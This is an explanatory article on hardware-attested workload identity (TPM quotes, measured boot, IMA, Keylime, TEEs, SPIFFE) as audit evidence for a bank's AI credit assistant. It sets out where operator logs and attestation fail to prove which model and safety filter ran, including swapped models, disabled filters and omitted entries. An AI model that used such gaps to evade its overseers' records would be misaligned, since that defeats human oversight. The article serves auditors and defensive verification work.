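# Hardware-attested workload identity as audit evidence for deployed AI systems

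## What does an auditor need to establish, and what is attestation?

Hardware-attested workload identity is a method of recording which machine and which program handled a piece of computing work, so that an outsider can check the record afterwards. A security chip signs a statement about the software that its machine loaded, and an issuing service gives the running program a name and a signed credential. Attestation is the general term for a signed statement, checkable by a remote party, about the identity and state of a machine or program. Companies use attestation to decide, for example, whether a laptop may join a network or whether a server may receive confidential data. An auditor of an AI system usually wants to use it to establish what happened in the past, which is harder.

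Suppose a bank has an AI assistant that helps its loan officers assess credit applications. The assistant runs an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, on the bank's own server with graphics processors (GPUs). On 4 March, the assistant wrote that an applicant's income was too unstable to support the loan. The applicant disputes this, and in June an auditor asks what produced the answer. The bank replies that the assistant ran model version 3 behind a fixed safety filter, a program that screens each answer before the officer sees it.

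The auditor could ask the assistant the same question again, but that would test the June system. Red-team evaluations, in which testers try to provoke failures, can expose faults in a deployed model. But according to *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), they cannot verify that the model being served, even now, is the expected checkpoint, or saved version. So the auditor has to work from records. The bank has plenty of monitoring, which informs a regulator of what happened. *Beyond Training* (2026) separates this from verification, which establishes that the monitoring report is true.

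### What the bank's own logs prove

The bank hands over its log. The entry for 4 March contains the officer's question, the answer, the time, the words "model version 3" and "filter on", a hash and a digital signature.

A hash is a short fingerprint that a public procedure computes from a file of any length. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file that shares it. An auditor who holds the hash of a document can tell whether a copy is exact. Logging software often stores each entry's hash in the next entry, forming a hash chain. If someone changes an old entry, it no longer matches the hash stored in the entry after it.

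A digital signature depends on a pair of keys. The holder keeps the private key and uses it to compute the signature from the message. Anyone else can have the public key and use it to check that the signature was made with the matching private key for exactly this message. The check uses only the message, the signature and the public key, with no information about the computer that did the signing.

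If every hash and signature in the bank's log checks out, the auditor knows that some program with access to the bank's logging key signed the words "model version 3", and that nobody without the key has edited them. The auditor still doesn't know what software held the key. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, points out that every field in such a record comes from the same software whose integrity is in question. If someone swaps the model or disables the safety filter, the records can still be well formed and correctly signed.

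An honest bank could also produce false entries. An engineer might return the server to version 2 for a week while colleagues repair a fault in version 3, and forget to update the configuration file from which the logging software copies the version label. Every entry from that week would pass verification despite naming the wrong version.

In *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, Schneier and Kelsey (1998) designed a log for a computer that an attacker might one day take over. After each entry, the computer replaces its authentication key with a hash of that key and erases the old one. Because the hash can't be reversed, an intruder who seizes the machine cannot recover the earlier keys or forge the earlier entries. A trusted machine that knows the first key can recompute all the others, check the whole log and detect deletions. But Schneier and Kelsey state that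 after the takeover the machine will write whatever the attacker wants, and that no security measure can prevent this.

The scheme would give some protection against the bank if the bank had no reason to falsify its log until June. If the auditor's firm had held the first key since January and the server had really erased the old keys, the bank could not rewrite its March entries undetected after the applicant complained. But the scheme would not prevent the bank from logging a false label in March, because the bank controlled the server from the first entry onwards.

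Missing entries are harder still. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives a short proof of why, which also applies to the bank. Suppose the assistant gave a hundred answers in March and the bank's software logged ninety-nine of them. The log can be identical, signatures included, to the one the software would have produced if the assistant had given only those ninety-nine. Any rule based only on the log must return the same verdict in both cases, so no sound rule of this kind can declare the log complete. Zhao also cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues on the log that an agent harness, the software that runs an AI agent, keeps about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of the 28 omissions and fabrications that the experimenters injected, while a log outside the harness flagged all 28. This is a single preprint with few cases, but one should expect the hash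 chain to miss them all, because it protects whatever entries the software writes.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) turns these differences into a scale from 0 to 3, based on the strongest adversary the evidence can withstand. An AI system's own account of itself gets 0. A log under the operator's control, such as the bank's, gets 1 because the AI system cannot alter it but the operator can. A log gets 2 if an outside witness holds a commitment to it, such as a hash, so that later tampering can be detected. Grade 3 is for records that resist fabrication even before that commitment is made. Hardware attestation is the main way to reach grade 3, assuming nobody has compromised the hardware.

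### Eight claims in one sentence

Better records will not help much while the bank's statement stays as vague as it is. For Zhao, a claim about an AI agent is auditable only when someone has fixed four things before looking at any record: the policy and its version, the actions and period that the claim covers, the records that would settle it with their writers, and the rule for deciding. (The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic logging, but does not specify which records settle which claim.) "The assistant ran model version 3 behind a fixed safety filter" names no period and no record. It also runs together several claims that need different evidence, and it invites the listener to add a few more. Taken apart, they are these:

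1. **The device is genuine.** The signatures come from a real security chip in a real server, and no software imitation produced them.
2. **The device booted the stated software.** This covers the firmware, the operating system and whatever else the bank listed for that server.
3. **The workload is the one that the bank named.** A server can run many programs, and the auditor cares about the one that serves the credit assistant.
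4. **The session ended at that workload.** The officer's encrypted connection reached this program, and no other machine answered in its place.
5. **The recorded output came from that session.** The text in the file is the text that the assistant produced on 4 March.
6. **No record is missing.** The bank has handed over every session in the period, including any in which the officer asked twice.
7. **The server loaded the stated model and settings.** The parameters were those of version 3, the filter was on, and the instructions and sampling settings were the approved ones.
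8. **The output was correct, safe or lawful.** The applicant's income really was too unstable, and the bank was entitled to use the answer as it did.

Any of these claims can fail while the others hold. In Sokolov's demonstration, only claim 1 failed. The signatures and comparisons worked as designed, but the security chip was emulated in software, so Sokolov presents the demonstration as a test of the protocol that supports no conclusion about real hardware. Claim 7 can fail on a genuine server running the right operating system, because the model's parameters are a data file and the machine may not have included a hash of that file in its signed state. Sokolov notes that not all deployments include it.

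Claim 8 differs from the others because even a faultless record of version 3's answer doesn't show that the answer was right. Ghanem and Al-Bander write that a badly designed audit with a high grade on their scale provides only "well-attested irrelevance".

Existing proposals cover only some of the eight claims. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a system similar to the bank's, in which a model scores applications for public money. It lists five checks that an outsider can make on a signed record: the signature chains back to the hardware maker, the software measurement matches the approved one, the output matches its hash, the application matches its hash, and the timestamp comes from a trusted source and predates any dispute. These checks bear on claims 1, 2, 5 and 7. They would not reveal an evaluation that was never logged or assess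 the merit of the score.

The auditor should also be ready to leave a claim open. Zhao allows three verdicts, "supported", "contradicted" and "undecidable", and asks an auditor who returns "undecidable" to name the record that would have settled the claim. If the bank lost its March attestation records in a storage migration, the auditor should report the loss as a finding about the bank's record-keeping and should not treat it as evidence that version 3 was absent.

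### Moving the key out of the bank's reach

Attestation changes who can use the signing key, and for what. The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that writes the specifications for such chips, explains the process in *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026). A device contains its own key pair and comes with a certificate from its vendor. The device signs claims about itself, and a verifier checks them against a policy. The bank owns the server, but it should not be able to copy the private key out of the chip or make the chip sign a measurement that the bank has chosen.

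That chip is typically a TPM (Trusted Platform Module), a security chip or firmware component that stores measurements and signs them with keys it does not release. A measurement is a hash of a piece of software or data, recorded before the machine uses that software or data. A TEE (trusted execution environment) is a processor-protected area that can report its own measurements and whose memory the host's software cannot read. A workload identity is a name and credential for a running program, not a person or a machine. SPIFFE is a widely known standard for such names.

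A TPM can help establish what the bank's server booted. If the server has no TEE, however, it is hard to support any claim that the model's memory was hidden from the bank's administrators, and a careful auditor would reject one.

The auditor uses certificates to check that a public key belongs to a real chip. A certificate is a signed statement that a certain public key belongs to a certain holder. An intermediate authority may sign the chip's certificate, and the manufacturer signs that authority's certificate with its root key. The auditor follows this certificate chain up to the root key, which is the only key the auditor needs in advance and must come from a source other than the bank. A valid chain establishes that the manufacturer vouched for the chip's key, but not that the manufacturer is trustworthy.

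A genuine signature can also be old. If the bank saved a good attestation in January, it could present the same one for March. To prevent this, the checking party usually sends a nonce, a fresh random number that the device includes in what it signs. The signature must then have been made after the nonce. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, cautions that the device may have collected the values long before it signed them. A signature that includes a nonce from 4 March could therefore cover measurements from a boot in February.

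An auditor who arrives in June cannot send a nonce to a session that ran in March. Someone other than the bank needs to have sent one at the time and kept the reply, because the bank could have chosen the supposedly random nonces in advance and collected signatures for later use.

### Who reports, who judges and who acts

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the internet's technical standards, published RFC 9334 by Birkholz and colleagues in January 2023. The RFC is an informational architecture, so it prescribes no particular protocol, and its main contribution is a set of roles.

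| Role | What it does | Who plays it for the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about its own state | The GPU server: its TPM, together with the firmware and software that feed measurements to the TPM |
| Verifier | Appraises the evidence and signs an attestation result | An outside appraisal service that the bank does not control |
| Relying party | Uses the result to make a decision | The auditor in June; in March, also the loan officers' application, which decides whether to open a session |
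| Endorser | Vouches for the device's ability to measure and sign | The manufacturer of the chip |
| Reference value provider | Supplies reference values, the measurements that approved components should produce | The firmware and operating-system suppliers, the model's publisher, and the bank for its own programs |

Evidence and attestation results are easy to confuse because both are signed and concern the same machine. Evidence is the set of signed measurements that the server reports, and an attestation result is the verifier's signed judgement of them. For example, the evidence for 4 March might contain the hash of an operating-system kernel, and the verifier might then state in the result that the kernel is on the approved list.

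*Attestation Results for Secure Interactions* (Voit, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard, proposes a common format for these judgements. The verifier separately rates the machine's hardware, configuration and executable files, among other aspects, as affirming, warning, contraindicated (the verifier considers this aspect untrustworthy) or none. "None" means that the verifier makes no assertion, so an auditor should not read it as a pass. Affirming ratings can also differ in what they cover. For executable files, one affirming value means that the machine loaded only approved files during and after boot, while another covers only the boot process. If the bank's assistant started an hour after boot, only the first value covers it.

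A relying party that accepts a verifier's results needs to trust only that verifier. The June auditor has reason to want the March evidence as well, because the auditor could then send the same measurements to a second verifier or check them against reference values that the first verifier never had.

RFC 9334 lets one organisation play several roles at once, which is sensible when a company checks its own laptops. In an audit, it can defeat the purpose of attestation. If the bank being audited runs the verifier, the attestation result is again just the bank's signed statement about itself. Sokolov treats the separation of these roles as the property that a self-report lacks.

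The last row of the table also has a weak spot, because it relies on the bank. The bank wrote the safety filter, so it is the natural source for the filter's reference value. A match then establishes that the server ran the filter the bank specified, but that filter could block nothing. According to the Trusted Computing Group, a software hash becomes meaningful only once it is tied to something like an audit of the code. Someone outside the bank therefore needs to have examined the filter, recorded its hash and kept the hash where the bank could not replace it, preferably before 4 March.

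## How does hardware sign a statement about a machine?

Claims 1 and 2 on the bank's list are that the device is genuine and that it booted the stated software. A TPM can support both because its private keys stay inside it and because software can add measurements to its registers but can't set a register to a chosen value. The Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019) lets a manufacturer build a TPM as a separate chip on the motherboard or as code that the main processor runs in a special mode. In both designs, the server's ordinary software can't access the TPM's memory directly and can only send it commands through a fixed interface.

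### Two keys and a challenge

The TPM's identity is its endorsement key (EK), a key pair it derives from a secret seed. Each TPM has its own seed, so no two should share an EK. The manufacturer normally signs a certificate for the public key, and the Trusted Computing Group's *TCG EK Credential Profile for TPM Family 2.0* (2026) specifies what the certificate contains.

The certificate shows that the TPM is genuine, but not that it is in the bank's server. A genuine TPM outside the server would have an equally good certificate. The Trusted Computing Group therefore also defines a platform certificate, typically issued by the server's manufacturer, which confirms that this TPM is attached to this machine. The auditor needs both certificates for claim 1.

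Most EKs cannot sign, so they cannot be used to sign the measurements directly, which would be the simplest design. According to *Endorsement Keys are (Generally) Decrypt-Only*, every TPM 2.0 must have an EK that only decrypts, and some have another that signs. The Trusted Computing Group discourages direct use of the EK for privacy reasons. If a laptop's permanent key appeared in every transaction, the recipients could pool their records and track its owner. A bank's server has the same design, although it hardly needs that protection.

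The TPM signs measurements with an attestation key (AK) instead, which the bank's administrators can create on the TPM at any time. The AK should be fixed to the TPM, meaning that this TPM created it and no duplicate can exist elsewhere. It should also be restricted, meaning that it signs only hashes the TPM itself has computed. Every statement a TPM generates about its own state begins with a fixed marker value, and the TPM will not use a restricted key to sign outside data that begins with this value. The bank therefore can't write a false list of measurements and have the AK sign it. It could do so with an unrestricted key, and the Trusted Computing Group warns that recipients should treat quotes from such a key as forgeable.

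An AK has no factory certificate, so somebody has to establish that it is in the same TPM as the certified EK. The usual procedure is credential activation, which Microsoft's *Key Attestation* describes as a way to transfer trust from the EK to the attestation key. In the bank's case, the outside appraisal service would run it when the bank installs the server:

1. The server sends the service its EK certificate, the AK's public key and the AK's attributes.
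2. The service follows the EK certificate to the manufacturer's root key and checks that the AK is restricted and fixed to its TPM.
3. The service picks a random secret and encrypts it so that only the private EK can unlock it. It also ties the encrypted package to the AK's name, a hash of the AK's public key and attributes.
4. The server passes the package to its TPM. The TPM unlocks it with the EK and checks that a key with exactly that name, including the private half, is loaded. Only then does it release the secret.
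5. The server returns the secret. If it matches the original, the service signs a certificate for the AK.

Suppose the bank had generated its AK in ordinary software so that it could sign anything. If the bank reported the key's real attributes, the service would reject the key at step 2. If it reported false ones, step 4 would fail, because a TPM does not load an outside private key with attributes that mark it as created by that TPM.

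The exchange proves only to the party that chose the secret that the AK is in the TPM. The service could have fabricated a transcript without any TPM, so a saved transcript is not proof for the auditor in June. The auditor can either accept the service's certificate for the AK or repeat the exchange. Repeating it works even three months later because the AK cannot move between TPMs. If it is in this TPM in June, it was also there when it signed the March quotes. The bank must still have both the server and the key, so the auditor should ask it to preserve them as soon as the dispute begins.

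### The arithmetic of a measured boot

A TPM stores only the measurements that other components send to it and cannot inspect the server itself. The components send these measurements in a procedure called measured boot. When the server powers on, the processor first runs a small piece of firmware called the core root of trust for measurement. This code hashes the next piece of firmware, sends the hash to the TPM and then starts that firmware. That firmware does the same for the boot loader, and the boot loader does the same for the operating-system kernel.

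Each component's hash reaches the TPM before the component runs. A tampered boot loader could send a false hash for the kernel, but it cannot remove its own hash, which is already in the TPM. However, nothing measures the first code that runs. The Trusted Computing Group calls such elements roots of trust and says they must be trusted "because misbehavior is not detectable".

The TPM keeps the measurements in its platform configuration registers (PCRs). Each PCR holds one hash value, which is 32 bytes long under the common SHA-256 function, and the registers for the boot process start at zero when the server powers on. To record a measurement, the TPM extends a register:

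**PCR_new = H(PCR_old || measurement)**

H is the hash function, and || joins two values end to end. One register can combine any number of measurements this way. If F, B and K are the measurements of the firmware, boot loader and kernel, the final value is H(H(H(0 || F) || B) || K).

Suppose H is a toy function that multiplies the old value by 7, adds the measurement and keeps the remainder after division by 101. Suppose also that the measurements are 12 for the firmware, 45 for the boot loader and 30 for the kernel.

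| Boot | After first step | After second step | Final value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware, boot loader, kernel | 12 | 28 | 24 |
| Same order, altered boot loader (46) | 12 | 29 | 31 |
| Firmware, kernel, boot loader | 12 | 13 | 35 |

Altering the boot loader changes the second value, and every later value depends on it. The last row uses the approved components, but the final value still differs because the TPM multiplies the old value before adding the next measurement.

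The toy function would be useless in a real TPM because an attacker using the altered boot loader could choose a kernel that measures 23 and still get 24. With SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find a measurement that produces the original final value.

Measured boot records what a machine loads but doesn't prevent any of it from running. The Trusted Computing Group's stated philosophy is that a platform may enter any state, including an insecure one, but must report that state accurately. Secure Boot is a separate mechanism that blocks software without an accepted signature from starting, and a server can use both.

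### What a quote contains and how to check it

The verifier obtains the register values through a quote, which the TPM signs with the AK. *TPM2 Quote* lists its fields:

- the marker value that begins every statement generated by a TPM, and a code for the type of statement
- the name of the signing key
- data supplied by the caller, usually a nonce, which the TPM copies without interpreting it
- the TPM's clock, its counts of resets and restarts, and a flag for whether the clock reading is reliable
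- the version of the TPM's own firmware
- the list of selected PCRs and a single digest of their values

A quote doesn't include the PCR values themselves, so the server has to read them separately. If a program extends a register between the reading and the quote, the values won't match even though the quote is valid. The Trusted Computing Group suggests reading the registers before and after the quote, or checking the values against the quote on the server and repeating the quote until they match.

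For the March session, the auditor would check the quote in this order:

1. **The key.** Follow the AK's certificate to the party that ran credential activation, and decide whether to trust that party.
2. **The signature.** Verify it over the whole structure with the AK's public key.
3. **The marker and type.** Confirm that the TPM generated the statement and that it is a quote.
4. **The nonce.** Compare it with the nonce that the outside service sent and archived on 4 March.
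5. **The selection.** Confirm that the quote covers every register on which the claim depends. A quote over an unused register can pass all the other cryptographic checks.
6. **The digest.** Join the supplied PCR values in the specified order, hash them and compare the result with the signed digest.
7. **The event log.** The server keeps a list of the individual measurements. Start at zero, extend each one in turn and check that the results equal the PCR values.
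8. **The reference values.** Compare each measurement in the log with the approved ones.

The event log needs no signature, because a missing, added, altered or misplaced measurement would make step 7 fail. But the replay protects only the hashes, which don't always cover the component descriptions that firmware logs also contain. An auditor should therefore identify the kernel by its hash, not by its description.

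Sokolov ran a shorter version of these checks on the emulated TPM. A quote from the good state with a fresh nonce passed. When Sokolov extended a register with a different digest to simulate a swapped model, the signature remained valid but the register values no longer matched the reference. An old quote checked against a new nonce failed the freshness check. The register mismatch is the most useful result to an auditor because it is positive evidence of a discrepancy, signed by the machine under suspicion.

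Step 8 requires deciding what counts as approved. The verifier can keep a list of acceptable hashes, which identifies exact versions but needs an update whenever a supplier changes a file. If the server recorded which supplier signed the code, the verifier can also rely on that. This method keeps working after routine updates, but the auditor can't use it to tell whether the bank ran this year's kernel or an older one with a known flaw. The Trusted Computing Group notes that revoking particular software modules often requires a record of both the hash and the signer.

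The reset and restart counters help show whether a server restarted between two quotes, which a nonce can't do because a fresh quote may cover an old boot. Suppose the outside service collected quotes at 9:00 and 17:00 on 4 March, and the disputed session took place at 11:20. If the same AK signed both quotes and neither counter changed, the server did not restart in between, so both quotes and the session belong to the same boot. The TPM adds a fixed offset to the counters for most keys to make tracking harder, but the difference between two readings from the same key remains correct.

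Quotes also have to remain credible for as long as a dispute can last. Most TPMs in use sign with RSA or elliptic-curve keys. Someone with a large enough quantum computer could break these keys and forge a quote for a past date. The Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Library* page lists Version 185, from March 2026, as the current specification. According to the group's *New computing specification implements PQC measures to protect users from quantum attacks* (2026), this version adds the quantum-resistant algorithms ML-KEM, which endorsement keys can use, and ML-DSA, which attestation keys can use. Older TPMs will remain in servers for years, so the bank should also deposit hashes of its quotes with an outside party soon after making them.

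### Files loaded after boot

Measured boot usually ends with the kernel and its startup files, so it does not cover the credit assistant and its safety filter, which start later. Linux can extend measurement to them with its Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA). Before a program runs or a file is read, the kernel checks whether a measurement policy covers the file. If it does, the kernel hashes the file, adds the hash and the file's path to a list, and extends a register, normally PCR 10. If the file changes, the kernel measures it again at the next use that the policy covers. The first entry in the list is a digest of the boot registers, which connects the later measurements to the boot.

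PCR 10 has no single correct value because, as the toy example showed, its final value depends on the order in which files load. Linux starts many services in parallel, so two boots with identical software can load their files in different orders. The verifier therefore has to replay the whole IMA list and look up each entry separately, which can mean thousands of files on a busy server.

The policy also determines what an auditor can learn from the list. Suppose the bank wrote its safety filter in Python and starts it by passing the script to the Python interpreter. If the policy covers only executed programs, the list would include the interpreter's hash but not the filter's, because the interpreter reads the script as a file. The list would be the same whichever filter the bank used. It can support a claim about the filter only if the policy covers files that the interpreter reads, so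 the auditor should ask for the March policy along with the March list.

A single quote taken at installation would be weak evidence of the machine's state in March, so the check has to be repeated. Keylime, an open-source system for attesting many machines, automates this. An agent runs on each server, a registrar carries out credential activation and records the keys, and a verifier repeatedly requests quotes, each with a new nonce. The agent returns each quote with the IMA list, and the verifier compares the entries with a list of approved files. If a check fails, Keylime can alert other systems so that they stop trusting the server. Sokolov calls Keylime the closest existing system to the one in the demonstration, except that it checks the integrity of machines rather than individual records of an AI agent's actions.

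If an unapproved program runs for ten seconds between two Keylime checks and the policy covers it, its hash stays in the list and in PCR 10 until the server restarts, so the next quote will reveal it. An auditor should therefore want a quote taken after the disputed session, because an earlier one cannot cover what the server loaded during the session. A restart clears the register, so measurements made between the last quote and the restart can be lost. If the bank's server was checked every minute, at most a minute of measurements could disappear this way, and the reset counter would show that a restart had occurred.

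Keylime's main purpose is to detect a bad server while it is running. For an audit, the verifier also has to archive its nonces, the quotes, the lists and the policy in force at the time, and somebody other than the bank has to run the verifier.

### How often the TPM can sign

The bank might prefer a quote for every answer, so that there are no gaps, but the TPM's speed largely determines whether that is possible. A separate TPM chip has a small processor and, according to the Trusted Computing Group, often connects to the server through a low-performance interface. As a rule of thumb, a quote on such a chip takes 0.1 to 1 second, depending on the chip model and the signature algorithm. That range is too wide to design a system around, so the bank should time its own hardware under load.

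If a quote takes half a second and the TPM handles one command at a time, it can produce at most two quotes a second, or 7,200 an hour. That would be enough for a few hundred loan officers who each ask a question every several minutes, but not for a public chatbot that answers hundreds of requests a second. Even at the bank, each quote could add half a second to the wait if the officer's screen showed the answer only after the signature was ready.

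A busier service can combine the hashes of many requests into one hash and include it in the caller-supplied data of a single quote. One signature a minute could then cover any number of answers. However, the newest records would have no hardware signature for up to a minute, and the operator could still alter them during that time.

### Virtual TPMs and TEE reports

If the bank moved the assistant to a cloud provider, it would probably rent a virtual machine with a virtual TPM, which is software the provider runs that responds to the same commands as a chip. It has PCRs and an EK and produces quotes, so most of the checks stay the same. But the provider typically signs the EK's certificate, so the auditor relies on the provider rather than on a chip's manufacturer. Details can also differ. *Endorsement Keys are (Generally) Decrypt-Only* notes that virtual TPMs in Google's cloud have a signing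 EK in addition to the usual decrypting one.

A virtual TPM run by a cloud provider may be no weaker than a physical one as protection against tampering by the bank, because the bank would have no physical access to the provider's machines and no control over the software that holds the key. If the bank ran the virtual TPM in its own data centre, its administrators could control that software, and a quote would again amount to the bank's own statement. The auditor should find out who operates the layer beneath the virtual machine before relying on the quote.

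A TEE shields the programs on the machine, which neither kind of TPM does. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX are TEEs that protect whole virtual machines. Both isolate a virtual machine's memory from the host operating system and from the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026, *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments*). The processor also produces a signed report that includes the version of the security-critical firmware, whether debugging was on, and a measurement of what the virtual machine contained at launch.

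AMD processors sign with the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key, which is specific to the chip and its firmware version. On Intel processors, a protected program called the Quoting Enclave signs with a key whose certificates lead back to Intel. Both signed statements have a field for caller-supplied data, so a nonce works as it does in a TPM quote.

| | Physical TPM | Cloud virtual TPM | AMD SEV-SNP | Intel TDX |
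|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Boot components, and later files if IMA is on | The same, inside the virtual machine | The virtual machine's initial memory | The initial memory, plus later measurements in extendable registers |
| Does it isolate the workload from the host? | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Who signs | The TPM, with its AK | The provider's TPM software, with its AK | The processor, with a chip-specific key | Intel's Quoting Enclave |
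| Who vouches for the key | TPM manufacturer, usually through an attestation authority | Cloud provider | AMD | Intel |

The AMD report has no registers like PCRs that software can extend after launch. Its measurement may cover only the virtual machine's firmware, in which case the auditor can't use it to identify which filter the bank started an hour later. Some systems therefore run a virtual TPM inside the protected virtual machine. The processor's report then covers the virtual TPM's code and can include a hash of its AK, and the virtual TPM measures the boot and later files. The auditor gets a detailed list without having to trust the provider's hypervisor for it.

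SEV-SNP and TDX isolate a virtual machine from its host, but they do not protect it from people who can log in to the virtual machine itself. They treat a bank engineer with administrator rights there as part of the workload. A processor's TEE also does not automatically protect the GPU that runs the model, and the GPU needs its own attestation.

### What a valid quote leaves open

If the March quote passes all eight steps, the auditor has good evidence that a particular server loaded particular approved files. An attacker could still have exploited a fault in the running assistant to change its instructions in memory without touching any file. IMA would have nothing new to hash, so every later quote would match the reference values. Spina and colleagues give the example of a kernel rootkit, malicious code hidden in the operating system, which can infect a machine after it has passed boot-time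 attestation. A TEE would keep the host's administrators from making such a change, but it would not repair the fault in the assistant.

Spina and colleagues propose also measuring the running kernel and processes at regular intervals. This can involve examining gigabytes of memory, so their design appraises the measurements inside or next to the protected environment and sends out only a signed verdict. That saves bandwidth and keeps sensitive details private, but if the raw measurements were never kept, the bank's auditor can't appraise them again in June with better reference values. The bank would need to keep them under encryption, or the auditor would have to accept the March verdict.

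Approved software can also be faulty. A kernel might be on the approved list in March and turn out in May to have a flaw that gives any local user full control. The March measurements would be unchanged, but a verifier with the May information should judge them more severely. The auditor can conclude that the kernel offered less protection than its approval implied, but not that anyone exploited the flaw.

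Some of the inputs that determine an answer are not in any measured file. The bank's assistant might fetch the filter's on/off setting from a database at the start of each session, and an administrator could switch the filter off there for an afternoon. The filter's hash would still be in the IMA list, correctly signed, because the server had loaded the program. To show whether the filter was on, the assistant would have to record the setting as a measurement before using it.

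## What does a SPIFFE identity certify?

An auditor can learn from the IMA list that the assistant's files were on the bank's server, but not which running program answered the loan officer. Claim 3 on the bank's list is that the workload is the one the bank named. To support it, the bank must give the running program a name, and the program must be able to prove that the name is its own. SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is a standard for such names and proofs. SPIRE, its reference software, checks machines and programs and issues the credentials.

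### Names, trust domains and their keys

A workload's name under the standard is its SPIFFE ID, which has the same general format as a web address. The bank's assistant might have this one:

**spiffe://bank.example/credit/assistant**

The first part, bank.example, is the trust domain. It covers every workload that gets its identity from the same issuing authority, which the bank would usually run itself. The rest of the name, credit/assistant, identifies one workload within that domain.

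The SPIFFE project's overview defines a workload as a piece of software deployed with a particular configuration for a single purpose, and it allows one workload to run as several copies on several machines. If the bank ran the assistant on two GPU servers, both copies would have the same SPIFFE ID, so the auditor couldn't tell from the ID which server answered on 4 March. But the copies would have different keys, so the bank's issuing records could still link a certificate to a specific server.

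To check a SPIFFE identity, you need the trust domain's bundle, the current set of public keys that match the authority's signing keys. According to the SPIFFE specification for trust domains and bundles, an authority adds and revokes keys by publishing a new bundle that includes the new keys and omits the revoked ones. Each bundle should have a sequence number that rises with every change. In the specification's example, a root certificate is valid from 1 January to 1 April. On 15 February the authority adds a replacement that is valid until 1 July, and during the overlap a checker accepts identities signed under either certificate.

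If the bank had followed that calendar this year, the assistant's certificate for 4 March could depend on a root certificate that expired on 1 April and is missing from the June bundle. The auditor therefore needs the March bundle. Somebody outside the bank should have kept a copy or a hash of it, because otherwise the bank could create a new root key in June and present it as the one from March. The auditor should also ask why any key disappeared. The bank may have retired it on schedule or withdrawn it after a theft, and the standard bundle format has no field for the reason.

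The specification strongly advises against using one root key for several trust domains. If the bank used the same key for production and for its test laboratory, a laboratory certificate would pass the signature check in production, and only a separate check of the domain name would catch it.

### Certificates and tokens

An SVID (SPIFFE Verifiable Identity Document) is a signed document that carries a single SPIFFE ID. It comes in two forms.

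An X.509-SVID is a certificate that identifies the holder of a key pair by its SPIFFE ID, in the same format that websites use. When the workload opens a connection with TLS, the standard protocol for encrypted connections, it signs data from that connection with the private key. An eavesdropper who copies the certificate can't do this without the private key. In mutual TLS, both ends present certificates.

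A JWT-SVID is a signed token, a short piece of text that the workload sends with a request. Anyone who obtains a copy can impersonate the workload until the token expires. The SPIFFE project therefore recommends certificates whenever possible. Tokens are still useful where a proxy or load balancer between two workloads ends the encrypted connection and opens a new one, because the first workload's certificate never reaches the second.

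This difference also matters in an audit file. On its own, a saved token or certificate shows that the authority issued it, but not who presented it. With a certificate, if the bank has also kept something the assistant signed with the private key, the auditor can establish that the holder of the key took part.

SVIDs are short-lived so that a stolen key soon becomes useless. *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment* (Vega, 2020) gives a typical lifetime of an hour or less, with one hour as the default. At that rate, a copy of the assistant that ran throughout March would have needed at least 744 certificates. The bank would have to archive them automatically, and the auditor would have to check each one against the time of the session, since all of them would have expired long before June.

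### How SPIRE issues an identity

SPIRE consists of a central server, which holds the signing keys, and an agent on every machine that runs workloads. Before a workload can get an identity, an administrator creates a registration entry on the server. The entry pairs a SPIFFE ID with selectors, the properties that a workload must have to receive that ID. In Vega's example, a payments service must run on a machine in a certain Amazon security group, in a certain Kubernetes namespace, under a certain service account and from a certain software image.

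Suppose the bank packages its assistant as a container, a program bundled with the files it needs, and manages its containers with Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system. The entry could look like this, with the hash shortened:

| Part of the entry | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE ID | spiffe://bank.example/credit/assistant | The name to issue |
| Parent | spiffe://bank.example/node/gpu-1 | Only the agent on this GPU server may request the name |
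| Selector | k8s:ns:credit | The program runs in the namespace "credit", a named group within Kubernetes |
| Selector | k8s:sa:assistant | The program runs under the Kubernetes service account "assistant" |
| Selector | k8s:container-image:assistant@sha256:9f2c… | The container started from the image with this hash |

SPIRE then issues the identity in five steps:

1. The agent on the GPU server contacts the SPIRE server and authenticates its machine, which SPIRE calls node attestation. In Vega's example, the agent presents an identity document from Amazon's cloud. The bank's own server could use its TPM.
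2. The SPIRE server sends the agent the registration entries that apply to that machine.
3. The assistant starts and requests an identity from the agent over a local connection. It needs no password. The agent gets information about the calling process from the Linux kernel, and its namespace, service account and image from the Kubernetes software on the same machine. It compares these properties with the selectors. This is workload attestation.
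4. If every selector matches, the agent generates a key pair and sends the SPIRE server a request to certify the public key. The SPIRE server signs the certificate, and the agent passes it to the assistant with the private key and the trust bundle. The private key never crosses the network.
5. Before the certificate expires, the agent supplies a new one with a new key.

The assistant needs no stored password, so there is none to leak. But step 3 depends entirely on the kernel and the Kubernetes software, and an attacker who controlled the kernel could make any program look like the assistant. Claim 3 is therefore only as strong as the evidence for claim 2, that the machine booted the stated software.

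### What the certificate establishes

The auditor can conclude from a valid certificate for 4 March that an authority in the trust domain bank.example gave the name credit/assistant to the holder of a specific private key for a specific hour. An ordinary SVID does not contain selectors, PCR values or a hash of the image. If the bank had used only the namespace selector in March and added the image hash in May, the certificates from both months would look alike. The auditor therefore needs the registration entry as it stood on 4 March and a record of who changed it and when.

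The SPIFFE ID also doesn't identify the model. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) separates four kinds of non-human identity. A model's identity is its trained weights, architecture and origin. An agent's identity is its configuration, such as its instructions and the tools it may use. A workload's identity belongs to a running process and, in the paper's words, "authenticates the container and not the content". A delegated identity records what a person or organisation has authorised the system to do. Someone could change the assistant's model and agent identities by replacing its weights and rewriting its instructions, and the program could still keep the same SPIFFE ID.

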